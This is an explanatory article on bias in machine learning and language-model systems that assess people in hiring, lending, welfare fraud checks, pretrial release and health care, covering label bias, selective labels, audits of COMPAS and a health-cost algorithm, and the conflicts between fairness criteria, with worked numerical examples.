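# Limits of bias reduction in machine learning models used to assess people

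## Models that score people and what bias in them means

Machine learning models help employers choose whom to interview, banks whom to lend to, benefit offices which claims to check, judges which defendants to release before trial, and hospitals which patients to treat first. Some are classifiers, which are trained on records of past cases and sort people into two classes, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. Others are large language models, general-purpose text systems that an organisation prompts to read a person's file and give a judgement. Researchers have found that both types often treat groups of people differently, and a large technical and legal literature now deals with reducing that bias. The literature contains disagreements partly because "bias" is used to mean at least three different things.

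### Where organisations use them

In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells applicant-screening software to large employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*). The plaintiff says the software shut him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). The ruling does not settle whether the software discriminated. The number of employers that screen this way is hard to establish, but in a private survey reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 35% of hiring managers said their companies use AI to screen or rank applications.

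Lenders have used statistical scores for much longer, and they have been slower to adopt language models. In the European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), ten of 13 European banks reported using AI for credit scoring, and none reported using generative AI for it. Staff usually make the final decision, though some banks automate small retail loans. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models are mostly built from decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no splits on the applicant's data, and warns against generalising from so small a sample. In Kenya, a central bank survey covered in Business Daily's *Credit risk assessment tops AI use by Kenyan lenders* found that half of lenders had not adopted AI. Among those that had, 65% used it for credit scoring.

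Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a classifier to assess requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first benefit payment. The tool's public record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the model's output as the probability that a request is fraudulent. A member of staff reviews each high-risk request and decides whether to approve it, without being told that the model flagged it. DWP made 1.4 million advances in 2024/25. It told a parliamentary committee that staff had rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years.

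American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which estimates whether a defendant will miss a hearing or face a new arrest if released before trial. *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from APPR, which trains courts to use the PSA, lists four states that apply it statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and reports a total of hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. In health care, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with conventional machine learning for emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, and tests the language models for bias by sex and race.

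### From a record to a decision

A classifier is trained on a table of past cases, with one row per person. The columns hold features, the recorded facts the model may use, and a label, the recorded outcome it learns to predict. DWP's features describe the claim, and its label comes from what happened to earlier requests for advances. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. For a new person with features x, the model computes a score s(x), typically an estimate of the probability that the outcome is present. The person is flagged if s(x) ≥ t, where t is a chosen threshold. *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness*, an online textbook chapter, gives 0.5 as a common choice for t, though an agency with few investigators may need a higher one. Lowering t flags more of the people who have the outcome, but also more of those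 who do not.

The PSA does much the same with arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors. Seven of them, including age, a pending charge and earlier convictions, go into the score for a new arrest. Each factor adds points according to how strongly it is related to the outcome, and a table converts the total into a score from 1 to 6. The developers derived the factors from about 750,000 past cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions. Each jurisdiction writes its own matrix linking scores to conditions of release, so the same score can have different consequences in neighbouring counties.

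Race and sex are not among the nine factors, but age is. All three are protected attributes, meaning that the law restricts unequal treatment based on them. Leaving such an attribute out of the table does not remove its traces, because other columns can act as proxies for it. A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for another. For example, an applicant's college or first name may stand in for their race. Labels are often proxies too, as when a court uses arrest records to stand in for crime. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives a medical example, in which the pain medication a doctor prescribed stands in for the pain the patient felt.

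An organisation can use a language model without supplying such a table. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a standing instruction tells the model to act as an HR manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should be offered a phone interview. The model then receives the firm, job title, location and date of the posting, followed by the candidate's profile as structured text, and returns the answer it computes as most probable. The employer cannot see or adjust a threshold in this setup, but could ask for a numerical rating instead and set a cut-off.

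Nobody selects the features a language model uses, and anything in the file can affect its answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for such influences in seven language models judging job, loan and university applications. Besides gender, race and religion, they found effects from Spanish fluency, English proficiency and the formality of the applicant's writing.

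### Three things that "bias" can mean

Statisticians usually use "bias" to mean systematic error, where the scores for some group run too high or too low compared with what then happens. For example, many American probation departments use a risk score called COMPAS. Women reoffend less often than men with the same score, according to *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of University of Toronto lecture notes, so a score that ignores sex overstates a woman's risk. Changing the sex on the form would not change such a score. If men and women had identical records, the score would flag them equally often but still overstate the women's risk.

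In public debate, "bias" more often means an outcome gap, where a decision falls on one group more often than on another, rightly or wrongly. The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) shows that such a gap can occur with or without signs of systematic error. The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and staff upheld the flags about equally often for both groups (a ratio of 0.97, statistically indistinguishable from 1). It flagged people aged 55 to 65 2.80 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but staff upheld the older group's flags only 0.58 times as often. The first gap therefore shows no sign of systematic error, while the second suggests that the model assesses older claimants poorly, and DWP decided to retrain it. This check is limited because it assumes the staff's verdicts are correct, so it would miss any mistake that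 the model and staff both make.

The remaining sense of bias is an attribute effect, where the decision changes when the protected attribute changes and everything else in the file stays the same. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for these causal shifts, and treat whether a given shift is unfair as a separate question. In one of their loan files, adding a single sentence about the applicant's religion turned a rejection into an approval, though the finances were identical. Over 2,500 applications, the model, Claude Sonnet 4, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a similar medical test, in which Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each, keeping the clinical facts constant. The models recommended mental health assessments for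 LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as for other groups.

An attribute effect can exist without any gap in the totals. Gao and colleagues gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the candidate's name, one distinctively Black and one distinctively White. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, produced yes answers 2.12 percentage points more often for the White names. Of the 13 later models, nine produced them more often for the Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. But each of those 13 models gave different answers for the two names in at least 547 pairs. Where the gap was close to zero, about as many of these differences favoured the Black name as the White name. Some differences may reflect the particular name more than the race it suggests, but the candidates affected would still have got a different answer under another name.

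Reducing one of these biases can introduce another. A COMPAS-like score that took account of sex would stop overstating women's risk, but it would give a man and a woman with the same record different scores. Race-specific thresholds pose the same problem. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) discusses a rule that detains white defendants who score above 4 and Black defendants only if they score above 6. Such a rule can narrow an outcome gap, but it detains a white defendant who scores 5 and releases a Black defendant with the same score.

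### A worked example with two groups

An example with small invented numbers shows these distinctions precisely. A tool flags people for investigation in two groups of 1,000. In group A, 500 people warrant investigation, and in group B, 300 do, so the groups' base rates are 50% and 30%. The tool flags 500 people in A, 350 of them correctly, and 300 in B, 210 of them correctly. A confusion table compares the tool's decisions with who actually warranted investigation.

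| Group A | Warrants investigation | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

| Group B | Warrants investigation | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 90 | 610 | 700 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Every rate is one cell, or the sum of two, divided by a total.

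| Rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 500/1,000 = 50% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| Precision: flagged people who warrant it | 350/500 = 70% | 210/300 = 70% |
| False negative rate: people who warrant it and go unflagged | 150/500 = 30% | 90/300 = 30% |
| False positive rate: people who do not warrant it and get flagged | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 12.9% |
| Unflagged people who do warrant it | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 12.9% |
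| All wrong decisions | 300/1,000 = 30% | 180/1,000 = 18% |

The agency that runs the tool can point out that its precision is 70% in both groups and that its false negative rate is also the same in both. But a person in group A who has done nothing to warrant investigation has a 30% chance of being flagged, 2.3 times the chance for a comparable person in group B. Both readings of the tables are correct. The same share of flags is mistaken in each group, but group A has 150 mistaken flags among 500 people who have done nothing to warrant investigation, while group B has 90 among 700.

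The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, the COMPAS risk score had labeled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. The company behind the score replied that it predicted equally well for both races. When rearrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect score generally cannot both predict equally well for each group and mislabel people who are not rearrested at the same rate in each group.

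Even a tool that sorts people into risk classes without error can have different false positive rates for different groups. In an example from the University of Toronto notes, 10% of the low-risk class and 80% of the high-risk class reoffend, and the tool flags everyone in the high-risk class. If 60% of one group and 50% of another are high-risk, precision is 80% in both groups, but the false positive rate is 25% in the first and 18.2% in the second.

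The invented tool clearly shows bias in the sense of an outcome gap, since it flags 50% of one group and 30% of the other. Whether it makes a systematic error depends on the measure. In each group, the number of people flagged equals the number who warrant investigation, so the tool does not over-flag either group in total. But an unflagged person in A is more than twice as likely to warrant investigation as an unflagged person in B. The tables don't show whether there is an attribute effect, because they could come from a tool that never reads group membership or from one that applies a different threshold to each group.

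### Where bias enters

The remedy depends on the source of the gap. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague has a model that learned from human ratings of job candidates and rates women as less suitable. He collects more data on women too, and nothing changes, because the new ratings carry the same prejudice as the old. Between the first record and the final decision there are five points at which bias can come in:

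- The label may follow the quantity of interest more closely in one group than in another, as arrests may follow crime.
- The records may contain too few people from a group, or may describe accurately a past that nobody wants to repeat.
- Training may fit a single pattern to everyone when the features mean different things in different groups.
- The threshold settles how each group's errors divide between mistaken flags and misses.
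- The people who receive the score may use it in ways its designers did not plan for, as when a judge reads more into a risk score than it can bear.

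## Choosing what to predict: how training data limits fairness

A classifier learns to reproduce its label, and most fairness checks compare its output with that same label. If an error affects both the training and test records, the check will usually miss it. Four faults in the data cause most of the problems, and more data can repair some of them but not others.

### Four faults in the records

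A model's training label may measure something other than the outcome of interest. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that wants to hire good employees and trains a model to predict performance-review scores. The choice is understandable because nobody can observe employee quality directly, but reviewers often mark some groups lower than their work deserves. The model could then pass a fairness check against the review scores while repeating the reviewers' prejudice. Past selection decisions used as labels have the same weakness. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) cites an admissions algorithm at St George's Medical School that was trained on earlier decisions and learned to screen out women and racial minorities. It also notes that the UK Department for Work and Pensions used inaccuracy in a claim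 as its label for fraud, which also covers honest mistakes.

A label can also measure the right outcome but be less accurate for one group. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) built diabetes models on a label that combined a blood test with a question about past diagnoses. If the label had relied on the question alone, people who seldom see a doctor would more often have been mistakenly labeled healthy, and the models could have understated the risk in groups with less access to care.

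Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for people whom an earlier decision selected. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them, and Amsterdam, which trained a model on past welfare investigations, had results only for people it had investigated. Suppose a bank approved 900 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 500 of 1,000 in another, and 90% of borrowers in both groups repaid. But if the bank knows nothing about the applicants it refused, the share of all applicants who would have repaid could be anywhere from 81% to 91% in the first group and from 45% to 95% in the second.

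The last fault is having too few records of a group. The model may then fit that group poorly, and any test of its accuracy for that group becomes imprecise. If a model misses 30% of cases, a test on 30 people who have the outcome estimates that rate with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. With 3,000 people, the margin is under two points.

These faults are common in the data researchers themselves use. Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 standard fairness datasets and found proxy labels in 69% of them and selection problems in 85%. They also found that the organisation's own policy affected the outcome in 85% of the datasets, as when a bank charges some borrowers more interest and so makes default more likely. Every dataset had at least one of the three problems.

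### A worked example of uneven recording

Two new hypothetical groups, C and D, have 1,000 people each. In each group, 300 people have committed fraud, a true rate of 30%. Investigators detect 80% of the cases in C and 50% of those in D, so the records contain 240 cases from C (24% of the group) and 150 from D (15%).

A model trained on these records, with features that reveal group membership, will give an average score of 0.24 in C and 0.15 in D. It can pass a calibration test, which checks whether people with the same score have the recorded outcome equally often in each group, even though its scores misstate the true probabilities. If detection depends only on the group and investigators never record an innocent person as guilty, the recorded probability r equals the detection rate d times the true probability p, so p = r/d. A score of 0.24 then means a true probability of 30% in C and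 48% in D. With a threshold of 0.20, the agency flags people in C once their true probability reaches 25%, but people in D only once it reaches 40%. This puts group C at a disadvantage in a fraud investigation, but it would put group D at a disadvantage if the score decided who got medical help.

A model that is right about everyone can also fail. For example, a tool that flags exactly the 300 people in each group who committed fraud could fail when an auditor compares its flags with the records.

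| Measured against the records | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 240/300 = 80% | 150/300 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 60/760 = 7.9% | 150/850 = 17.6% |
| False negative rate | 0/240 = 0% | 0/150 = 0% |

The tool makes no mistakes, but the auditor would conclude that it wrongly flags people in D more than twice as often. The false negative rate is correct because the detected cases in this example are a random sample of all cases in each group. If investigators mostly caught the clumsier fraudsters, that rate could be wrong too.

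The records alone can't show whether investigators missed cases. Investigators would record rates of 24% and 15% if those were the true rates and they caught everyone, or if the true rates were 30% and 18.75% and they caught 80% of cases in both groups.

### Health cost as a proxy for health need

Label bias is a systematic difference between the recorded label and the outcome of interest. Its founding case comes from American health care, where health systems use algorithms to choose patients with complex illnesses for expensive programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the inputs, scores and training label of one widely used commercial algorithm. It used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. At the hospital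 studied, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The scores were close to calibrated for cost but not for health. At the median score, Black patients had later costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were less healthy than White patients with similar scores.

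Both results can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport and inflexible jobs, as well as distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. A model that predicts these costs accurately will necessarily understate Black patients' needs.

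According to the paper's abstract, remedying the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers calculated that figure by simulating the replacement of healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which isn't available when a model makes its prediction.

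Changing the label had a smaller but still large effect. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, one to predict total cost, one to predict avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and one to predict the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost label and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions label. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at predicting cost. The patients it chose accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for those chosen by the total-cost model.

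Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random, and 29.2% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions had been enrolled.

Coots and colleagues read the case as evidence that choosing the target carefully can fix label bias, at least in some circumstances. It helped that the hospital already held diagnoses and laboratory results, whereas courts have no comparable record of undetected crime. Even the count of chronic conditions depends partly on a doctor having diagnosed them, so it may still understate the needs of patients who get less care.

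### When extra features make prediction worse

Where no better label exists, designers can still choose the features, and the usual advice is to include everything available. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this can improve prediction of the proxy while worsening prediction of the real outcome. For example, two people might each have four past arrests, but one lives where police detect 80% of offences and the other where they detect 50%. Their records suggest that the first has committed about five offences and the second about eight, so the first is probably less likely to offend again. Yet in the paper's model of arrests, people in the heavily policed area are more likely to be rearrested than others with the same record. A risk model trained on arrests, with neighbourhood as a feature, therefore raises the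 first person's score when it should lower it.

Their rule concerns whether to add a feature Z to a model that already uses features X. If, given X, Z correlates positively with the proxy label and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse, leaving Z out improves prediction of the true outcome. The proof assumes that the model is linear in Z. An analyst can compute the first correlation from the records but not the second, because the records lack the true outcome.

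One study compared models with and without location, using data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county, but had to simulate who really reoffended. The model without location did better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were assumed to be less likely to offend than others of the same age and record. It did worse when they were assumed to be sufficiently more likely to offend. The study also tested health care models on a synthetic version of Obermeyer's data, which included a measure of the real outcome. There, a model trained to predict costs from 128 health features found more high-need patients than one with 150 features that also included past costs and demographics. It also enrolled more Black patients at every programme size tested.

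### Experiments with damaged training data

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, deliberately damaged training data to compare the faults directly. They used five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images, and left the test data unchanged. In one series of experiments, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In another, they changed some of that group's positive labels, such as a high income or no reoffending, to negative ones. Their main measure was the gap between the groups' true positive rates, meaning the share of people with a positive label whom the model classifies as positive. Each figure below is an average over ten runs.

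| Data and groups compared | Original gap | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Income, married and unmarried | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, White and Black | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
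| Employment, White and other | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

Underrepresentation alone had no clear effect. Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group changed the gap by at most 0.03 in all eight comparisons, five of which are in the table. Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in two comparisons and significantly narrowed it in one. But changing only 20% of the positive labels widened the gap in seven of the eight comparisons, significantly in four.

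The last column helps explain where wrong labels did the most damage. It gives the AUC of a classifier that predicts group membership from the other features, which is the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the other features predict group membership well, the model can learn the false pattern for the disadvantaged group alone. When they predict it poorly, as in the employment data, the wrong labels lower the true positive rate of both groups and the gap between them grows less. Removing the features most closely related to the protected attribute reduced the effect of label bias.

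Ceccon and colleagues then combined the two faults. With 20% of the positive labels wrong, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training entirely produced a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons. Most of these differences were small relative to the variation between runs. The clearest was for marital status, where omitting the group reduced the gap by 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Omission could therefore be preferable when label bias is weak, but these results give little support for the claim that it usually is.

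These experiments treat the original labels as correct, so the COMPAS results cover only the errors added in the experiments, not the problems already in the arrest records. Adding records should also help more when features mean different things in each group, as with the smile detector described earlier, and seven datasets cannot cover every such case. The authors warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend saving scarce, well-labelled records of disadvantaged groups for testing.

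### How much error would overturn a finding

An auditor who suspects that some labels are wrong can use sensitivity analysis to work out how many would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. In the first section's tables, the false positive rate was 30% in group A (150 of 500 people) and 12.9% in group B (90 of 700). Suppose 5% of the labels in each group are wrong, in the pattern that shrinks the gap most. In A, 50 of the people counted as wrongly flagged did warrant investigation, so the rate falls to 100/450, or 22.2%. In B, 50 of the people counted as correctly flagged did not, so the rate rises to 140/750, or 18.7%. If 7% of the labels are wrong in the same pattern, the rates become 18.6% in A and 20.8% in B, and B's is now higher.

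Fawkes and colleagues automate this reasoning for more complicated cases. The analyst first draws a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities influence which, to express how the recorded data differ from the desired data. The next step is to choose a limit δ on the fault, such as the share of wrong labels or the share of people missing. A solver then searches every population that fits both the records and the graph for the lowest and highest possible values of the fairness measure Q:

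min Q ≤ true Q ≤ max Q, over all populations with P(recorded label ≠ true label) ≤ δ.

Repeating the search with larger values of δ shows where the range becomes too wide to be useful. One test used census income data and a model trained to satisfy equalized odds, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. With up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing, the upper bound on the gap reached the largest value possible. This is a worst case, and the real errors may be far less damaging. But without further evidence about the labels, a reported gap near zero would not rule it out.

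Across the 14 datasets, demographic parity was the most robust measure, and measures based on precision were the most fragile. Demographic parity compares only the share of each group that is selected, so wrong labels cannot affect it, although people missing from the data can.

The bounds also depend on the assumptions in the graph. When Fawkes and colleagues re-analysed COMPAS, they first assumed that everyone recorded as reoffending had done so, which meant the only errors were undetected offences. They then added the assumption that the only facts about a defendant that affect detection are race and whether they reoffended. This let them calculate the false negative rate exactly, as in groups C and D above. The exact figure is misleading if that assumption is false, and they advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible.

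### Testing whether a model predicts something else

A model may also predict something that nobody intended it to predict. Coston tests for this using discriminant validity, an idea from psychology that a questionnaire for depression, for example, should not measure anxiety instead. The analyst names one or more acceptable outcomes and one unacceptable one, such as race. For each outcome, the analyst uses held-out data to fit a separate adjustment that converts the model's score into a probability. The test then compares the prediction errors person by person. It starts by assuming that the model predicts the unacceptable outcome at least as well as an acceptable one, and the model passes only if the data contradict this. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may be too small.

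Coston applied the test to a model that predicted first-year law school grades from undergraduate grades and admission test scores. The three acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was predicted less accurately than all three acceptable outcomes for 45.7% of students. It failed for race, which was predicted more accurately than all three for 91% of students.

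The 91% is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the students in the data are White. After the adjustment, even a score unrelated to race would give every student a 93% probability of being White, so its error would be small for nearly all of them. The AUC does not depend on how common each race is, and it supports the same conclusion more directly. It is 0.89 for race, compared with 0.63 to 0.76 for the three measures of success. The racial imbalance in the data may matter more for a second model, which Coston trained to suppress information about race. That model also failed, although its scores correlated less strongly with race (0.10) than with any of the measures of success (0.14 to 0.21).

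For COMPAS, the test did not establish that the score predicts rearrest better than it predicts being under 25. The result for race also failed, with a p-value of 0.0255, just above the 0.025 cut-off. Even if COMPAS had passed, rearrest would still be a poor proxy for crime, and the data would still exclude defendants who stayed in detention and had no chance to reoffend.

### What more data can repair

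Collecting more records of the same kind fixes only a shortage of records. Reweighting, which counts some records more heavily during training, changes the mix of cases but does not make any label more accurate. Fixing the other faults requires a different kind of data.

The remedy for a proxy label is to measure something closer to the real outcome, and a small sample may be enough to choose between candidate labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method that used 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest using a small sample with true outcomes to decide which features to keep, even when the sample is too small to train a model.

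When outcomes are recorded unevenly across groups, the remedy is a measurement that works equally well in each group, such as a blood test given to everyone. When people supply the labels, repeated ratings can help. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides a rater's error into the difficulty of the case, the rater's lasting tendencies and temporary lapses, such as those caused by tiredness. If several managers rate the same employees more than once, an analyst can tell a harsh manager from an inconsistent one. But repeated ratings do not expose the error if all the managers underrate the same group to the same degree, because their ratings agree.

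Correcting for selective labels requires outcomes for people whom the organisation would normally reject. A lender can approve a random sample of them and accept that some will default. A court has much less freedom to release defendants it considers dangerous, so researchers must estimate the missing outcomes. Those estimates depend on assumptions about how detained and released defendants differ.

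Some of these assumptions cannot be checked from the records, including how often each group's cases go undetected, whether detected cases resemble undetected ones, and whether rejected people would have behaved like accepted people with the same features. Ceccon and colleagues propose a warning measure for label bias that needs no outside data and is based on how well a model separates positive from negative cases in each group. The measure rose in most of their datasets when they added wrong labels, though barely in COMPAS. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

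## Choosing a fairness criterion: which ones conflict and by how much

A fairness criterion states which quantity should be equal between groups, or which people a model should treat alike. The hypothetical tool for groups A and B has a precision of 70% in both groups, but its false positive rate is 30% in A and 12.9% in B, so it meets one criterion and fails another. When base rates differ, no model that makes mistakes can meet all the common criteria exactly. It may still come close, depending on the base rates, the model's accuracy and the number of people it flags. The calculations below assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, so they don't include any additional error from wrong labels.

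### Six criteria and whom they protect

| Criterion | What it requires | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The model flags or selects the same share of each group | Groups that past decisions shut out or singled out |
| Equalized odds | False positive and false negative rates are the same in each group | People about whom the model is wrong |
| Equal precision | The same share of flagged people have the outcome in each group | Whoever acts on the flag |
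| Calibration | At every score, the outcome is equally frequent in each group | Whoever acts on the score |
| Individual fairness | Similar people get similar scores | Anyone who fares worse than a comparable person |
| Counterfactual fairness | A person would get the same decision as a member of another group | People whose group membership has shaped their record |

Demographic parity is the only group criterion here that doesn't require outcome data, so an auditor can check it without knowing which decisions were right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional selection, but hard to justify for predicting crime. If the true base rates differ between groups, even a model that makes no mistakes will violate it.

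*The impossibility of “fairness”* (Miconi, 2017) associates equalized odds with the defendant, who wants to know how likely the model is to flag an innocent person. It associates equal precision with the judge, who wants to know how likely a flagged person is to be guilty.

If a tool is calibrated, a score of 0.6 means a 60% risk in every group, and the same holds for every other score. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Fairness and Calibration* that without calibration, a score of 0.6 could mean a higher risk for white defendants than for Black ones, which would give judges an incentive to take race into account when reading it. Precision can still differ between groups when scores are calibrated. Suppose a tool flags everyone who scores above 0.5. In one group, half the flagged people score 0.6 and half score 0.9, while in the other they all score 0.6. Precision is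 then 75% in the first group and 60% in the second, although the scores are calibrated in both.

Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in 2012. Someone first defines a distance d(a, b) that measures how much two people differ for the purpose at hand. The model's scores for them may then differ by no more than that distance:

|s(a) − s(b)| ≤ d(a, b).

Choosing how to measure the distance between people is hard. Two job applicants with the same skills but different degrees may be close together or far apart, depending on what the employer thinks the degrees are worth. That opinion may contain the prejudice the criterion is supposed to prevent.

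Kusner and colleagues (2017) introduced counterfactual fairness. It requires more than the name-swapping experiments described earlier, which changed nothing else in the file. If an applicant's race affected where they grew up, and that affected their income, then the counterfactual applicant has a different income too. Estimating that income requires a causal model of the applicant's life, and the records alone rarely show whether such a model is right.

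### Penalties and help

The group criteria matter differently depending on what happens to flagged people. If a flag leads to investigation or detention, mistaken flags do the harm, so the false positive rate is the figure to compare. Chouldechova works this out for a simple sentencing rule that gives flagged defendants the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the groups' average sentences differ by

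(longest − shortest) × (difference in false positive rates).

If people predicted to reoffend were sentenced to 12 months and everyone else to none, people in group A who would not reoffend would serve about two months more on average than such people in group B, because group A has a higher false positive rate.

If a model flags people for help, the people harmed are those it misses, so the false negative rate matters more. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a school that predicts which pupils will fail ninth grade and offers them tutoring. The school may want to select equal numbers of privileged and underprivileged pupils, and to miss struggling pupils equally often in both groups. A pupil who gets tutoring by mistake loses little but takes someone else's place, so a school with few places will also care about precision.

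Chouldechova contrasts risk scores that inform bail or sentencing with one that American federal courts use to direct efforts at reducing reoffending, where a high score can bring a benefit. A fairness criterion that suits one of these uses may not suit the other.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The 2016 dispute between ProPublica and the company behind COMPAS was about which fairness criterion to use. ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 and matched them with criminal records. It treated a score of 5 or higher, on a scale of 1 to 10, as a flag, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The figures below are calculated from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

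| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (reoffended) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share flagged | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Besides the gap in false positive rates described earlier, COMPAS wrongly rated white reoffenders as low risk far more often than Black ones. Northpointe, the company that made it, defended the tool on the grounds that its precision was similar for both races, and Flores and colleagues showed that its scores were also calibrated. ProPublica answered that this defense reflected the point of view of the tool's customers, mainly judges, and that the tool looked very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

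Chouldechova found that large gaps in the error rates remained when only scores of 8 and above counted as a flag, a higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics thought too low. Criminal history does not fully explain the gap either. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge.

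Miconi also notes that, in the same data, COMPAS flagged 14% more Black defendants than went on to reoffend, but 12% fewer white defendants than did. Those percentages depend on the number of reoffenders, which ProPublica had overstated. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the mistake and finds an overall two-year reoffending rate of 36.2% instead of 45.1%. The correction also changes precision but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

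### Why equal precision brings unequal error rates

Chouldechova showed that COMPAS could not have equalised precision and both error rates, given the difference in base rates. Take a group with base rate p, and write PPV (positive predictive value) for precision, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. As shares of the whole group, correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) and mistaken flags make up (1 − p) × FPR. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. With a precision of 70%, for example, 30 mistaken flags accompany every 70 correct ones. Therefore

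(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing both sides by 1 − p gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates are proportional to the odds of the outcome, p/(1 − p). These odds are 1 in group A and 0.43 in group B, so the false positive rate in A must be 2.3 times the rate in B, whatever kind of model the agency uses.

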